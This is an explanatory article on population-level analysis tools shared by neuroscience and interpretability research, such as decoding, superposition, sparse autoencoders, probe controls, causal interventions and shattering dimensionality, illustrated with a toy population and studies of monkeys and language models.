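# Population-level analysis tools shared between neuroscience and interpretability

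## Why do neuroscience and interpretability both analyse whole populations of neurons?

Population-level analysis uses the joint activity of many neurons, rather than one neuron at a time, to find out what a network represents. Neuroscientists developed most of its methods to analyse recordings from animals and people. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain the inner workings of artificial neural networks such as language models, have since adopted several of them: population decoding, shattering dimensionality, the participation ratio, demixed principal component analysis and representational similarity analysis. Neuroscientists have in turn begun to apply sparse dictionary learning, now best known as a tool for analysing language models, to brain recordings.

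Both fields turned to populations because single neurons often respond to things with no obvious connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two examples. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responds to scholarly citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). Researchers can't tell which of these four is present from that neuron's activity alone, but they may be able to if they look at many neurons together.

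"Unit" can refer to whatever a researcher measures: a biological neuron, a recording site, a voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan) or an artificial neuron. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) borrows the term from neuroscience for the coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. A neutral term is useful there because those coordinates are not neurons.

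### Linear and nonlinear mixing

A unit has mixed selectivity when its response depends on several variables. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second at rest, 15 times when the animal sees a red object, and 13 times when the current task is to report colour. If the two effects add, the neuron fires 18 times a second when both conditions hold, and the mixing is linear. If it fires 30 times, or stays at 10, the mixing is nonlinear. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixing statistically, as an interaction effect in an analysis of variance. In the extreme case, a cell responds to one combination of properties but to none of them alone.

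Researchers have not settled how much of the mixing in real brains is nonlinear. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review, reports that recordings show little purely linear mixing. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two cortical areas it compared, with more in the prefrontal one. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues on theoretical grounds that nonlinear mixing should be common throughout the brain, because mixed codes carry information more reliably and efficiently even when no task requires the combination.

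Some tasks require combining variables. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, animals had to remember a cue, combine it with what they saw later, and turn left or right. The rewarded side depended on whether the two matched (their exclusive-or), so neither was enough on its own to find the reward. The researchers found neurons that mixed memory and vision nonlinearly, each active on a single type of trial. Neurons carrying the exclusive-or were spread in a graded way across the back of the cortex, not confined to one area.

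### A population small enough to write down

Take two variables, *a* and *b*, each either +1 or −1, and a population whose activity is

x = a·u + b·v + 0.3·ab·w + noise

Here x is the activity vector, which lists each unit's activity at one moment. The vectors u, v and w are directions, which are fixed sets of weights over the units. To read the activity along a direction, one multiplies each unit's activity by its weight and adds up the results. The three directions have length one and are perpendicular, so a reading along u is unaffected by activity along v or w. The noise is Gaussian and independent along the three directions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 along each.

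With three units, one possible choice is u = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), v = (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and w = (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). The table below shows the average activities in the four conditions, one for each combination of *a* and *b*. Negative numbers mean activity below the unit's own mean.

| | a = +1, b = +1 | a = +1, b = −1 | a = −1, b = +1 | a = −1, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.10 | 1.23 | −1.43 | 0.10 |
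| Unit 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.20 |
| Unit 3 | 1.20 | −0.53 | 0.13 | −0.80 |

Single-neuron analysis examines one row at a time. Unit 1 seems uninformative on its own because its activity is the same in the first and last conditions, even though both variables flip between them. Population analysis instead combines the values in each column. The sum of the first column weighted by u is 1.00, and the same sum for the last column is −1.00. The population therefore represents *a* exactly, up to noise, even though no single unit does.

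The *ab* term is the nonlinear part. The product *ab* is +1 when the variables agree and −1 when they differ, so it is the exclusive-or with signs in place of true and false. Without this term, every unit is a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, and the four conditions form a flat square in activity space. The two conditions where the variables agree are at diagonally opposite corners, so no straight cut can separate them from the other two. The *ab* term raises one diagonal by 0.3 along w and lowers the other by the same amount, which makes a flat cut between them possible. This cut separates them poorly because the shift is no larger than the noise, and a single reading along w has the right sign about 84% of the time.

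### Polysemantic units and superposition

Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents. The term means much the same as mixed selectivity, but neuroscientists usually speak of mixing between variables that they chose and controlled, while "polysemantic" tends to describe what someone found by looking through the inputs that activate a neuron. Both terms describe single units, whereas superposition describes the whole population's code. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, define it as linearly representing more concepts than there are neurons. In a space of three units, at most three directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a fourth feature has to overlap with at least one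 of the others, and a reading of one will pick up some of another.

A population can have polysemantic units without superposition, although people often treat such units as evidence of it. In the toy population, all three units mix every feature, but the feature directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two neurons each respond to one feature and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost. The paper therefore defines superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still recover every feature to within a stated error.

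Their smallest example puts two features into one unit. Each feature is 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, and the unit's activity is the first minus the second. A nonlinear decoder takes the positive part of the activity as the first feature and the positive part of its negative as the second. This fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². The decoder recovers a share of each feature's variance equal to 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore requires features to be sparse (absent most of the time), and it usually requires a nonlinear step to remove the interference. The definition of mixed selectivity has no counterpart to either condition.

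The supposed benefits of nonlinear mixing and superposition also differ. Nonlinear mixing spreads the conditions over more dimensions, which lets a simple readout draw more distinctions among them, while superposition fits more features into a fixed number of units. A code can do one of these well and the other badly. Shi and colleagues cite work by Orhan and Ma in which mixing two stimuli made it harder to recover each of them separately, under a model with nonnegative weights and no thresholding.

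Training can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models with extremely sparse activity, in the limit with one neuron active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two words, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

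### The argument for going back to single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that interpretability had given up on neurons too early. They studied the MLP neurons of language models, which are the hidden units in each layer's feed-forward block. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features that dictionary learning extracts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and disputes that superposition explained the classic examples in InceptionV1.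 Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in another Qwen model have one main role, counting positive and negative activity separately, but cautions that this figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

Much of the dispute is over what counts as one thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output and report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Judged by its inputs, that neuron is as polysemantic as the one for cats and cars, but its output is a single name. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that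 the inputs which most activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a trained neuron, which is a reason for both camps to be wary of labelling units by eye.

These results weaken the old argument that single neurons in a language model are unreadable, but they do less to weaken the case for analysing populations. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. The residual stream has no neurons, so it can't be analysed one neuron at a time. And nobody has shown anything comparable for cortex, where experimenters record only a small sample of neurons and can't choose them freely.

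### The sparse coding model

Most work on superposition starts from one equation:

y = Az

The vector y holds the activities of n units. The vector z holds the values of d features, where d is larger than n and most of the values are zero at any moment. Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature. For a given y, infinitely many z satisfy y = Az, because there are more unknowns than equations. Sparsity narrows the choice. If only k features are nonzero, Shi and colleagues explain, on the order of k·log(d/k) units are enough to recover them, given a suitable A and a decoder that searches for sparse solutions. A single linear map that works for every such combination needs roughly k² units.

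In practice nobody knows A either. Sparse dictionary learning estimates it from many samples of y, and the usual method in interpretability is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer:

ŷ = c + D·ReLU(E(y − c) + e)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and e turn the activity into a long list of hidden values, called latents; the columns of D are the learned directions; c is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared difference between y and its reconstruction ŷ, plus a penalty on the sum of the latents that pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activity vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They preferred SAEs to classical dictionary algorithms partly because SAEs can handle that much data. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot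 access.

A latent is a guess at a feature, and the guess can be wrong, as the toy population shows. Its natural description has three features, *a*, *b* and *ab*, and none of them is ever zero, so the sparsity assumption fails. An SAE could reconstruct the average activity with one latent per variable and sign, at a penalty of 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3 per sample. It could also use four latents, one per condition, with exactly one active at a time and a penalty of about 1.45. The second solution has the lower penalty, but none of its latents represents *a* or *b*. In real models, good evaluation scores don't establish that an SAE has found the right features. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

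Interpretability took this mathematics from neuroscience but reversed the role of the neurons. When Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996, y was a patch of a natural photograph and z was the activity of model neurons, which were the sparse causes that explained the image. The learned directions, which make up the dictionary, resembled the patterns to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond. In interpretability, y is the activity of the neurons, and z is the set of sparse causes that the researcher hopes to find behind it. This is a harder task, because Olshausen and Field could compare their dictionary with decades of recordings from visual cortex, whereas for a language model, as Shi and colleagues note, the dictionary has to identify a representation that nobody knows beforehand.

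### How the data differ

Even if the same equation fits both brains and artificial networks, a tool may not work on both, because the measurements are so different. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists ways in which artificial networks are easier to study than brains.

The plainest difference between brains and artificial networks is noise. An animal's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same picture, so experimenters repeat each condition and average the responses. An artificial network with its randomness switched off gives identical activity for identical input, so any variation within a "condition" comes from differences in the input. A method that averages away this variation as noise will therefore discard content when applied to a language model.

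The two fields also differ in how many of the units they can record. A researcher studying an artificial network has access to every unit and the weights that connect them, and can return to the same network years later. In the canonical copy of InceptionV1, for example, a given car detector has the same unit number for everyone who studies it. A neuroscientist records only a sample of neurons and eventually loses access to it. In the prefrontal recordings that Shi and colleagues review, the estimated dimension of the activity reached its maximum only after the analysts enlarged the population by resampling the recorded neurons. A small sample also makes "more features than units" nearly meaningless, because the number of units then depends on the electrode.

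Researchers can show an artificial network orders of magnitude more stimuli than they can show an animal, because the animal tires and recording sessions end. The essay describes collecting responses to millions of natural images as routine for artificial networks, and the SAE training set above had billions of samples. Having fewer stimuli makes it much harder to estimate a dictionary with thousands of directions, though it matters little for a decoder that separates two conditions.

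How much researchers can prove depends on how freely they can intervene. Shone and Dunlap could switch off any neuron and see what the model then wrote. Optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, lets neuroscientists do something similar, but more coarsely. In the navigation experiment, researchers used it to find which areas of cortex the animals needed, then relied on imaging to see what the neurons in those areas encoded.

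The last difference is an advantage for neuroscience, where experiments usually cross a few variables in a grid, like the four columns of the toy table, with labels known in advance and each combination repeated many times. Language models run on free text, where nobody has labelled the variables, some combinations never occur, and topic, style and grammar all change together. Tools that need the full grid can be used on a language model only if someone writes prompts for every combination. Dictionary learning works on unlabelled free text, but there is then no list of variables to check its results against.

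## What does it show that a variable can be decoded from a population?

Anyone who knows the direction u can read *a* from the toy population with one weighted sum, but an experimenter has to estimate u from recorded trials. Population decoding is the standard way to make and check that estimate.

### From trials to an accuracy score

*NeuroDecodeR* (Meyers, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher starts with a set of trials, each with an activity vector and a label for the condition that produced it, and splits them into several parts, say five. The researcher then fits a linear decoder to four of the parts and uses it to predict the labels of the trials in the fifth. The decoder predicts each label by comparing a weighted sum of the activities with a threshold. Cross-validation repeats this process with each part held out in turn and averages the results.

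A decoder's accuracy means little unless it is measured on trials held out from training. When there are more units than trials, a linear decoder can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers also shuffle the labels and rerun the whole analysis, often hundreds of times, to find the range of accuracies to expect when activity and labels are unrelated.

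In the toy population, the fitted weights for *a* approach u as the number of trials grows. The reading is then +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds 3.3 standard deviations in the opposite direction. The accuracy is about 99.96%, compared with 75% for the best threshold on unit 1 alone.

For the exclusive-or, the best direction is w, and its accuracy of about 84% slightly overstates how well the population encodes the variable. This is because, even with no *ab* term, a linear boundary that separates one corner of the square from the other three would classify about 74% of trials correctly, by getting three of the four conditions right and the fourth wrong.

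### Populations assembled from different days

Electrodes often reach only a few neurons at a time, so neuroscientists build pseudo-populations. They take one trial from a neuron recorded on Monday, another trial of the same condition from a neuron recorded on Tuesday, and combine the activities into one vector as if they had occurred together. *Anterior cingulate cortex monitors action state and action content* used pseudo-populations of 10 to 50 neurons and set aside a quarter of the trials for testing before assembling any vectors. Splitting the data after assembly could have put the same trial in both the training and test sets.

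*Go/No-Go task engagement enhances population representation of target stimuli* points out that building a pseudo-population removes all contribution from noise correlations, the fluctuations that neurons share from trial to trial. This can make decoding accuracy look too high or too low. Suppose two neurons both average +1 in one condition and −1 in the other, with a noise standard deviation of 1. If their noise is independent, a decoder that adds their activity is right 92% of the time. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, the shared noise also adds up, and accuracy falls to 88%. If the correlation is still 0.5 but one neuron's averages are reversed, the decoder subtracts one neuron's activity from the other's, which cancels much of the shared noise, and accuracy rises to 98%. A pseudo-population would give 92% in all three cases.

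The discrepancy grows with population size. With a hundred neurons that share both their preference and their noise, decoding from a pseudo-population appears almost perfect, while accuracy for the real population stays near 92% no matter how many neurons one adds.

### Visual search in frontal and parietal cortex

In *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction*, Sapountzis, Antoniadou and Gregoriou (2025) trained two monkeys to find a target among eight stimuli. In some displays, a distractor stood out by its colour, and it was never the target. The researchers recorded 534 units in the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps direct the gaze, and 598 in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of parietal cortex. They had at most four electrodes in each area per day, so they pooled units across sessions.

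A linear decoder predicted which of five positions held the target and, separately, which held the distractor, using activity from 150 to 200 milliseconds after the display appeared. Each analysis drew ten trials per position and used five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy exceeded 80% for both stimuli in both areas, compared with 20% by chance, and was higher in the frontal eye field.

They also tested each unit on its own, to see whether its firing rate varied with either position:

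| Firing rate varies with | Frontal eye field | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Both positions (mixed) | 45.2% | 26.4% |
| Distractor position only | 32.3% | 25.7% |
| Target position only | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| Neither | 16.8% | 37.5% |

The mixed units accounted for much of the decoding accuracy, and on average, position explained more of their firing than it did for most of the specialised units. But "mixed" here means only that a unit passed two separate tests. The analysis didn't test for an interaction between the two positions, so it doesn't show how much of the mixing was nonlinear. When the researchers looked for directions that carried both positions at once, units that had passed neither test contributed about as much weight as the mixed ones, so discarding them after the single-unit tests would have lost part of the code.

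Sapountzis and colleagues acknowledge that pooling sessions ignores correlations between neurons, and argue that their comparisons between areas and conditions still hold. That seems reasonable, but the 80% figure could be too high or too low for a real population.

The monkeys directed fewer than 4% of their eye movements at the distractor, yet its position could be decoded as accurately as a target's would need to be. Decoding accuracy would be the same whether the brain uses that signal to steer the eyes away or just hasn't removed it.

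### The same method in language models

Interpretability researchers call a linear decoder a linear probe. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to brain-imaging studies of the early 2000s, and several groups brought it to artificial networks around 2016. The steps are the same, including shuffling the labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models made a three-way classification with 69% to 91% accuracy. After the researchers shuffled the labels, average accuracy was 33.2%, which is chance.

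A high decoding score means less in a language model than in a neural recording, because the model has thousands of units per layer and no noise for a fixed input, which makes many variables easy to decode. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used the activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, to tell navigation problems from Boolean logic problems. A probe on the full activity vector was perfect at every layer, but single directions chosen at random also averaged 82.5%. The two kinds of problem use such different words that almost any direction separates them. Shuffling the labels wouldn't have revealed this, because the labels really are related to the activity.

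The more powerful the decoder, the weaker the evidence that successful decoding gives about what a population does. Neuroscientists call the extreme case "decoding from the retina". A flexible enough decoder can identify the objects an animal recognises from its retina, though the retina doesn't recognise objects. Ivanova and colleagues explain that the same holds for any network in which each layer is computed only from the one before. Processing can't add information about the input, so a flexible enough decoder can recover from an early layer whatever is decodable from a later one. To learn what each layer contributes, a researcher has to restrict the decoder.

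### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn the task. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. An ordinary shuffle of the labels would leave nothing consistent to memorise.

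A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe but 4.5 for the other. The hidden layer improved accuracy on real parts of speech by only 0.1 points, but gave the probe much more capacity to memorise. ELMo's layers also ranked differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Some of the first layer's advantage in accuracy may have come from word identity being easier to decode there.

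The method assumes that success on random tags is due only to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The score on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, because the activity encodes which word is present and the word determines the tag.

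Researchers now tend to design controls around the shortcut they suspect. For its probes of word-sequence statistics, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) lets no sequence appear in both training and test data, so memorising sequences can't help the probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a state's position within a model's written reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 of its main probes beat this control. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model saw a test during training, uses random labels and adds a second baseline, the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between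 the two sets of text.

These controls make it more credible that a probe decodes the intended variable, but none of them tests whether the network uses it.

### Information that is present and information that the network uses

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows with two examples that a brain region's usefulness to a decoder doesn't establish whether the region causes a response. In the first, an unrecorded region drives both a recorded region and the animal's response, so the recorded region predicts the response but has no effect on it. In the second, region A affects the response only through region B. Region A is a cause of the response, but it adds nothing to a decoder that already has region B's activity.

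In an artificial network, researchers can test directly whether the network uses a decoded direction by changing the activity along it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this for birth year in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" and fitted probes to the 4,096 layer-8 activities at the last token of the name. They then took pairs of people, such as one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the activity along the probe direction for the first person's name with that for the second's, leaving the rest unchanged. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

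They compared an ordinary least-squares probe with a ridge probe, which penalises large weights. For reference, they also trained a direction on the outcomes of the swaps, without regard to decoding. The errors below are mean squared errors, the first on the scaled birth year and the second in decades.

| Direction | Decoding error | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
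| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 |

With no swap at all the second error is also 13.7, so changing activity along the best-decoding direction did nothing.

The explanation is in how regression assigns weights. Describe the activity by its principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which it is uncorrelated. The weight on each one is

weight = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

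where cov is the covariance between the activity along that direction and the target, σ² is the variance of that activity, n is the number of samples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. A direction unrelated to birth year will still show a small covariance by accident, typically σ/√n when the target has a standard deviation of 1. Its least-squares weight is therefore about 1/(σ√n). With 8,000 people, a meaningless direction with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight near 0.01, but one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight above 1. The quietest directions dominate the probe, and the penalty stops this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

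Recorded neurons partly avoid this problem, because noise that is independent across units adds the same variance to every direction, which has much the same effect as λ/n. But they have a related problem, which Emneby and colleagues trace to work on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues. If one channel carries signal plus noise and another carries only the same noise, the best decoder subtracts the second from the first, giving the second channel as much weight as the first even though it carries no signal.

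Held-out data does not always expose a bad probe. In Llama it did, as the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on new names, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. Another test used a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process. To predict well, such a network has to track the probability of each hidden state. The least-squares probe read those probabilities about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but steering with it had almost no effect.

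The result is strong evidence against unpenalised probes and weaker evidence in favour of ridge probes. Emneby and colleagues used the swaps to choose the penalty, their language-model results come from one model, and even the best direction left much of the error. They also didn't test logistic probes, which are more common.

Other experiments also show that decodability and causal effect can differ. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strongest causal effect distinguished the two kinds of problem with only 54% accuracy, well below that of random directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, the parts of the representation that covered the objects strongly affected the answer, but the count was hard to decode from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from those parts,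 but they had no effect on the answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to rank latents by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared latents flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for latents only on the probe's list and 1% for random latents. The higher rate for shared latents is partly expected, because they were chosen in part for the answer's sensitivity to them. The 6% is more informative, because it means that much of what the probe reads has little effect on the model's answer.

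A model can also use the directions that decode a variable. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, took the principal component that best separated two languages and pushed activity along it while the model generated text. In one Qwen model, pushing from English towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same size in a random direction. Similar directions worked in seven models from four families, though the best layers varied and strong pushes in late layers often produced repetitive or broken text.

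### Deletion in models, lesions in brains

Pushing activity along a direction tests whether a change there is enough to alter behaviour. To test whether the network needs the information, researchers usually delete the direction instead, but the information can survive the deletion. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted probe directions from small sequence models and then fitted new probes to what remained. The new probes were as accurate as the old ones in every case tested. In Jiang's two-unit example, both units carry the same variable, y. If a probe reads only the first unit, deleting that unit disables the probe but leaves y in the second. The model's performance may collapse or stay the same, depending on which unit the model reads, and neither result shows whether the model needs y.

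Jiang's remedy, which builds on earlier work, is to keep fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all of these directions together reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 0.03. Most of the task performance therefore depended on representations that had seemed unused after a single deletion. The method can't remove information that is encoded nonlinearly.

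Neuroscientists face the same questions with less precise tools. To confirm that their electrodes were in the right place, Sapountzis and colleagues stimulated sites in the frontal eye field and evoked eye movements with currents below 50 microamperes. This shows that activity in the area can move the eyes, but not that the pattern their decoder found does so, because a current drives whatever cells are near the electrode tip. An equivalent of the birth-year swap would have to change one weighted combination of hundreds of neurons and leave every other combination unchanged.

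Intervening on LIP has given mixed results. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, stimulating neurons that represented one of two choices shifted the animals' decisions only slightly towards that choice. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that silencing LIP had no effect on judgements about the direction of motion, even though its neurons accumulate evidence during perceptual decisions. Silencing did reduce choices of the opposite side of space when animals could choose freely. Whether LIP's signals matter may therefore depend on the task.

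But a lesion that changes nothing is ambiguous because, as Jiang notes, another area may hold a copy of the variable. Brains can also adjust after a lesion, unlike a model with fixed weights. Animals with inactivated parietal cortex made worse decisions at first and then compensated, on two time scales. A lesion that causes a deficit is also hard to interpret, since it removes every variable the silenced neurons carried.

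### What a downstream reader could use

Even if decoding doesn't show that a variable is used, it may show that the variable is available. Ivanova and colleagues note that many neuroscientists use only linear decoders for this reason, because a weighted sum is a rough model of what the next area or layer can extract. The accuracy of the best possible linear decoder with access to every unit is an upper bound on the accuracy of any downstream reader that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of those units, because such a reader is itself a linear decoder.

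In the toy population, such a reader can't get the exclusive-or right more than 84% of the time, but a circuit that read *a* and *b* separately and then compared their signs would be right about 99.9% of the time. Real neurons may be able to do something similar, since dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs) perform nonlinear computations of their own. In a language model, an MLP neuron starts from a weighted sum of the normalised residual stream, but a whole layer of such neurons followed by another layer is far from linear. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, as *Excess Separability* also stresses.

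The bound is also harder to apply to brains, where a downstream area may receive input from thousands of neurons that the electrodes did not record, and can then outperform the experimenter's decoder. In an artificial network, the probe can use all the activity that the next layer receives, so a low score for the best linear probe rules out an accurate linear reader. A high score shows only that such a reader could exist. In the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, the output layer could have read the hidden-state probabilities almost perfectly along the least-squares directions, but changing the activity along those directions left its predictions almost unchanged.

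## How many distinctions does a population support, and do they carry over to new conditions?

A decoder tests one variable at a time, usually one the experimenter chose beforehand. Two measures from neuroscience describe how all the conditions are arranged in activity space. Shattering dimensionality measures how many groupings of the conditions a linear decoder can read out. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures whether a decoder trained on a grouping using some conditions also works on conditions left out of training. A population that scores very high on one measure often scores low on the other.

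### Counting groupings

A dichotomy is a division of the conditions into two groups. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label each of four conditions 0 or 1, including the two in which all four get the same label. Without its *ab* term, the toy population's conditions form a flat square, and a straight cut can reproduce every labelling except the exclusive-or and its reverse, which leaves 14. The *ab* term makes those two possible, but a decoder gets only 84% accuracy on them, compared with more than 99% on each of the others. The population therefore supports 14 dichotomies if the accuracy cut-off is 90%, and 16 if it is 80%.

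Researchers first used such a count on recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in succession and had to remember which they were and in what order they came. In some blocks it then had to recognise the same sequence when it appeared again, and in others it had to look at the two objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions, which allow 2²⁴ (about 17 million) labellings. The researchers estimated the number N of labellings that a linear decoder could reproduce on held-out trials and converted it to a dimension:

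d = log₂ N

During the delay after the second object, the dimension d reached its maximum of 24, so a single linear readout could have learned any yes-or-no rule about the 24 conditions. The 237 recorded neurons weren't enough to reach 24, so the researchers added artificial neurons, made by reassigning a real neuron's responses to different objects. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable, with the same amount of noise, gave a d of less than 8.

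The dimension was also related to the monkeys' mistakes. In the task that required looking at the objects in order, which has 12 conditions, d was close to 12 on correct trials and clearly lower on error trials. Yet a decoder could identify both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the animals don't seem to have forgotten what they saw. The difference in dimension remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's selectivity, but disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part. They suggest that influences unrelated to the task may disturb nonlinear mixing more than linear mixing. That would explain the errors if the animal needs the nonlinear part to choose its response, but the disturbance could also have caused the errors and the drop in dimension separately.

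Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use a version of the measure that needs no cut-off. They define shattering dimensionality as a linear decoder's mean accuracy over all balanced dichotomies, those with equal numbers of conditions on each side, so chance is 0.5. Four conditions have three balanced dichotomies, and eight have 35. In the toy population, the three are *a*, *b* and *ab*, with accuracies of 99.96%, 99.96% and 84%, so the shattering dimensionality is about 0.95. The mean does not show which groupings fail. A population from which all three variables could be decoded with 95% accuracy would also score 0.95.

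### Training on some conditions and testing on others

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures how well a decoder works on conditions it wasn't trained on. Ordinary cross-validation holds out only trials, so the decoder has already seen other trials of the same conditions. In an example from *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, a researcher trains a decoder to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes, then tests it on blue ones. If the decoder still works, the population represents shape in a way that doesn't depend on colour. Bernardi and colleagues average the accuracy over all the ways of choosing which conditions to hold out. They call a variable "abstract" if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions were at random positions in activity space.

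In the toy population, suppose a decoder learns *a* from the two conditions with *b* = +1. The difference between their average activities is 2u + 0.6w, so the decoder reads along that direction, which is tilted slightly away from u. In the two conditions with *b* = −1, the *ab* term has the opposite sign, which reduces the average reading from ±1.04 to ±0.87. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the decoder is still right 99.8% of the time, and this accuracy is the CCGP for *a*.

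For the exclusive-or, accuracy in the new conditions is about 0.2%, far below chance. In conditions with *a* = +1, the variables agree exactly when *b* is positive, so a decoder trained only on those conditions can't separate the two. It learns to use mostly *b*, which has a much larger effect on the activity. When *a* is −1, a positive *b* means that the variables disagree, so the decoder is nearly always wrong.

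The parallelism score measures the geometry behind this without training a decoder. For a balanced dichotomy, one pairs each condition on one side with a condition on the other and takes the difference between their average activities. These differences are the coding directions, and the score is the average cosine of the angles between them. Since there are several ways to pair the conditions, Bernardi and colleagues use the pairing with the highest average. For *a*, the two coding directions are 2u + 0.6w and 2u − 0.6w, and the score is

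(4 − 0.36) / (4 + 0.36) ≈ 0.83

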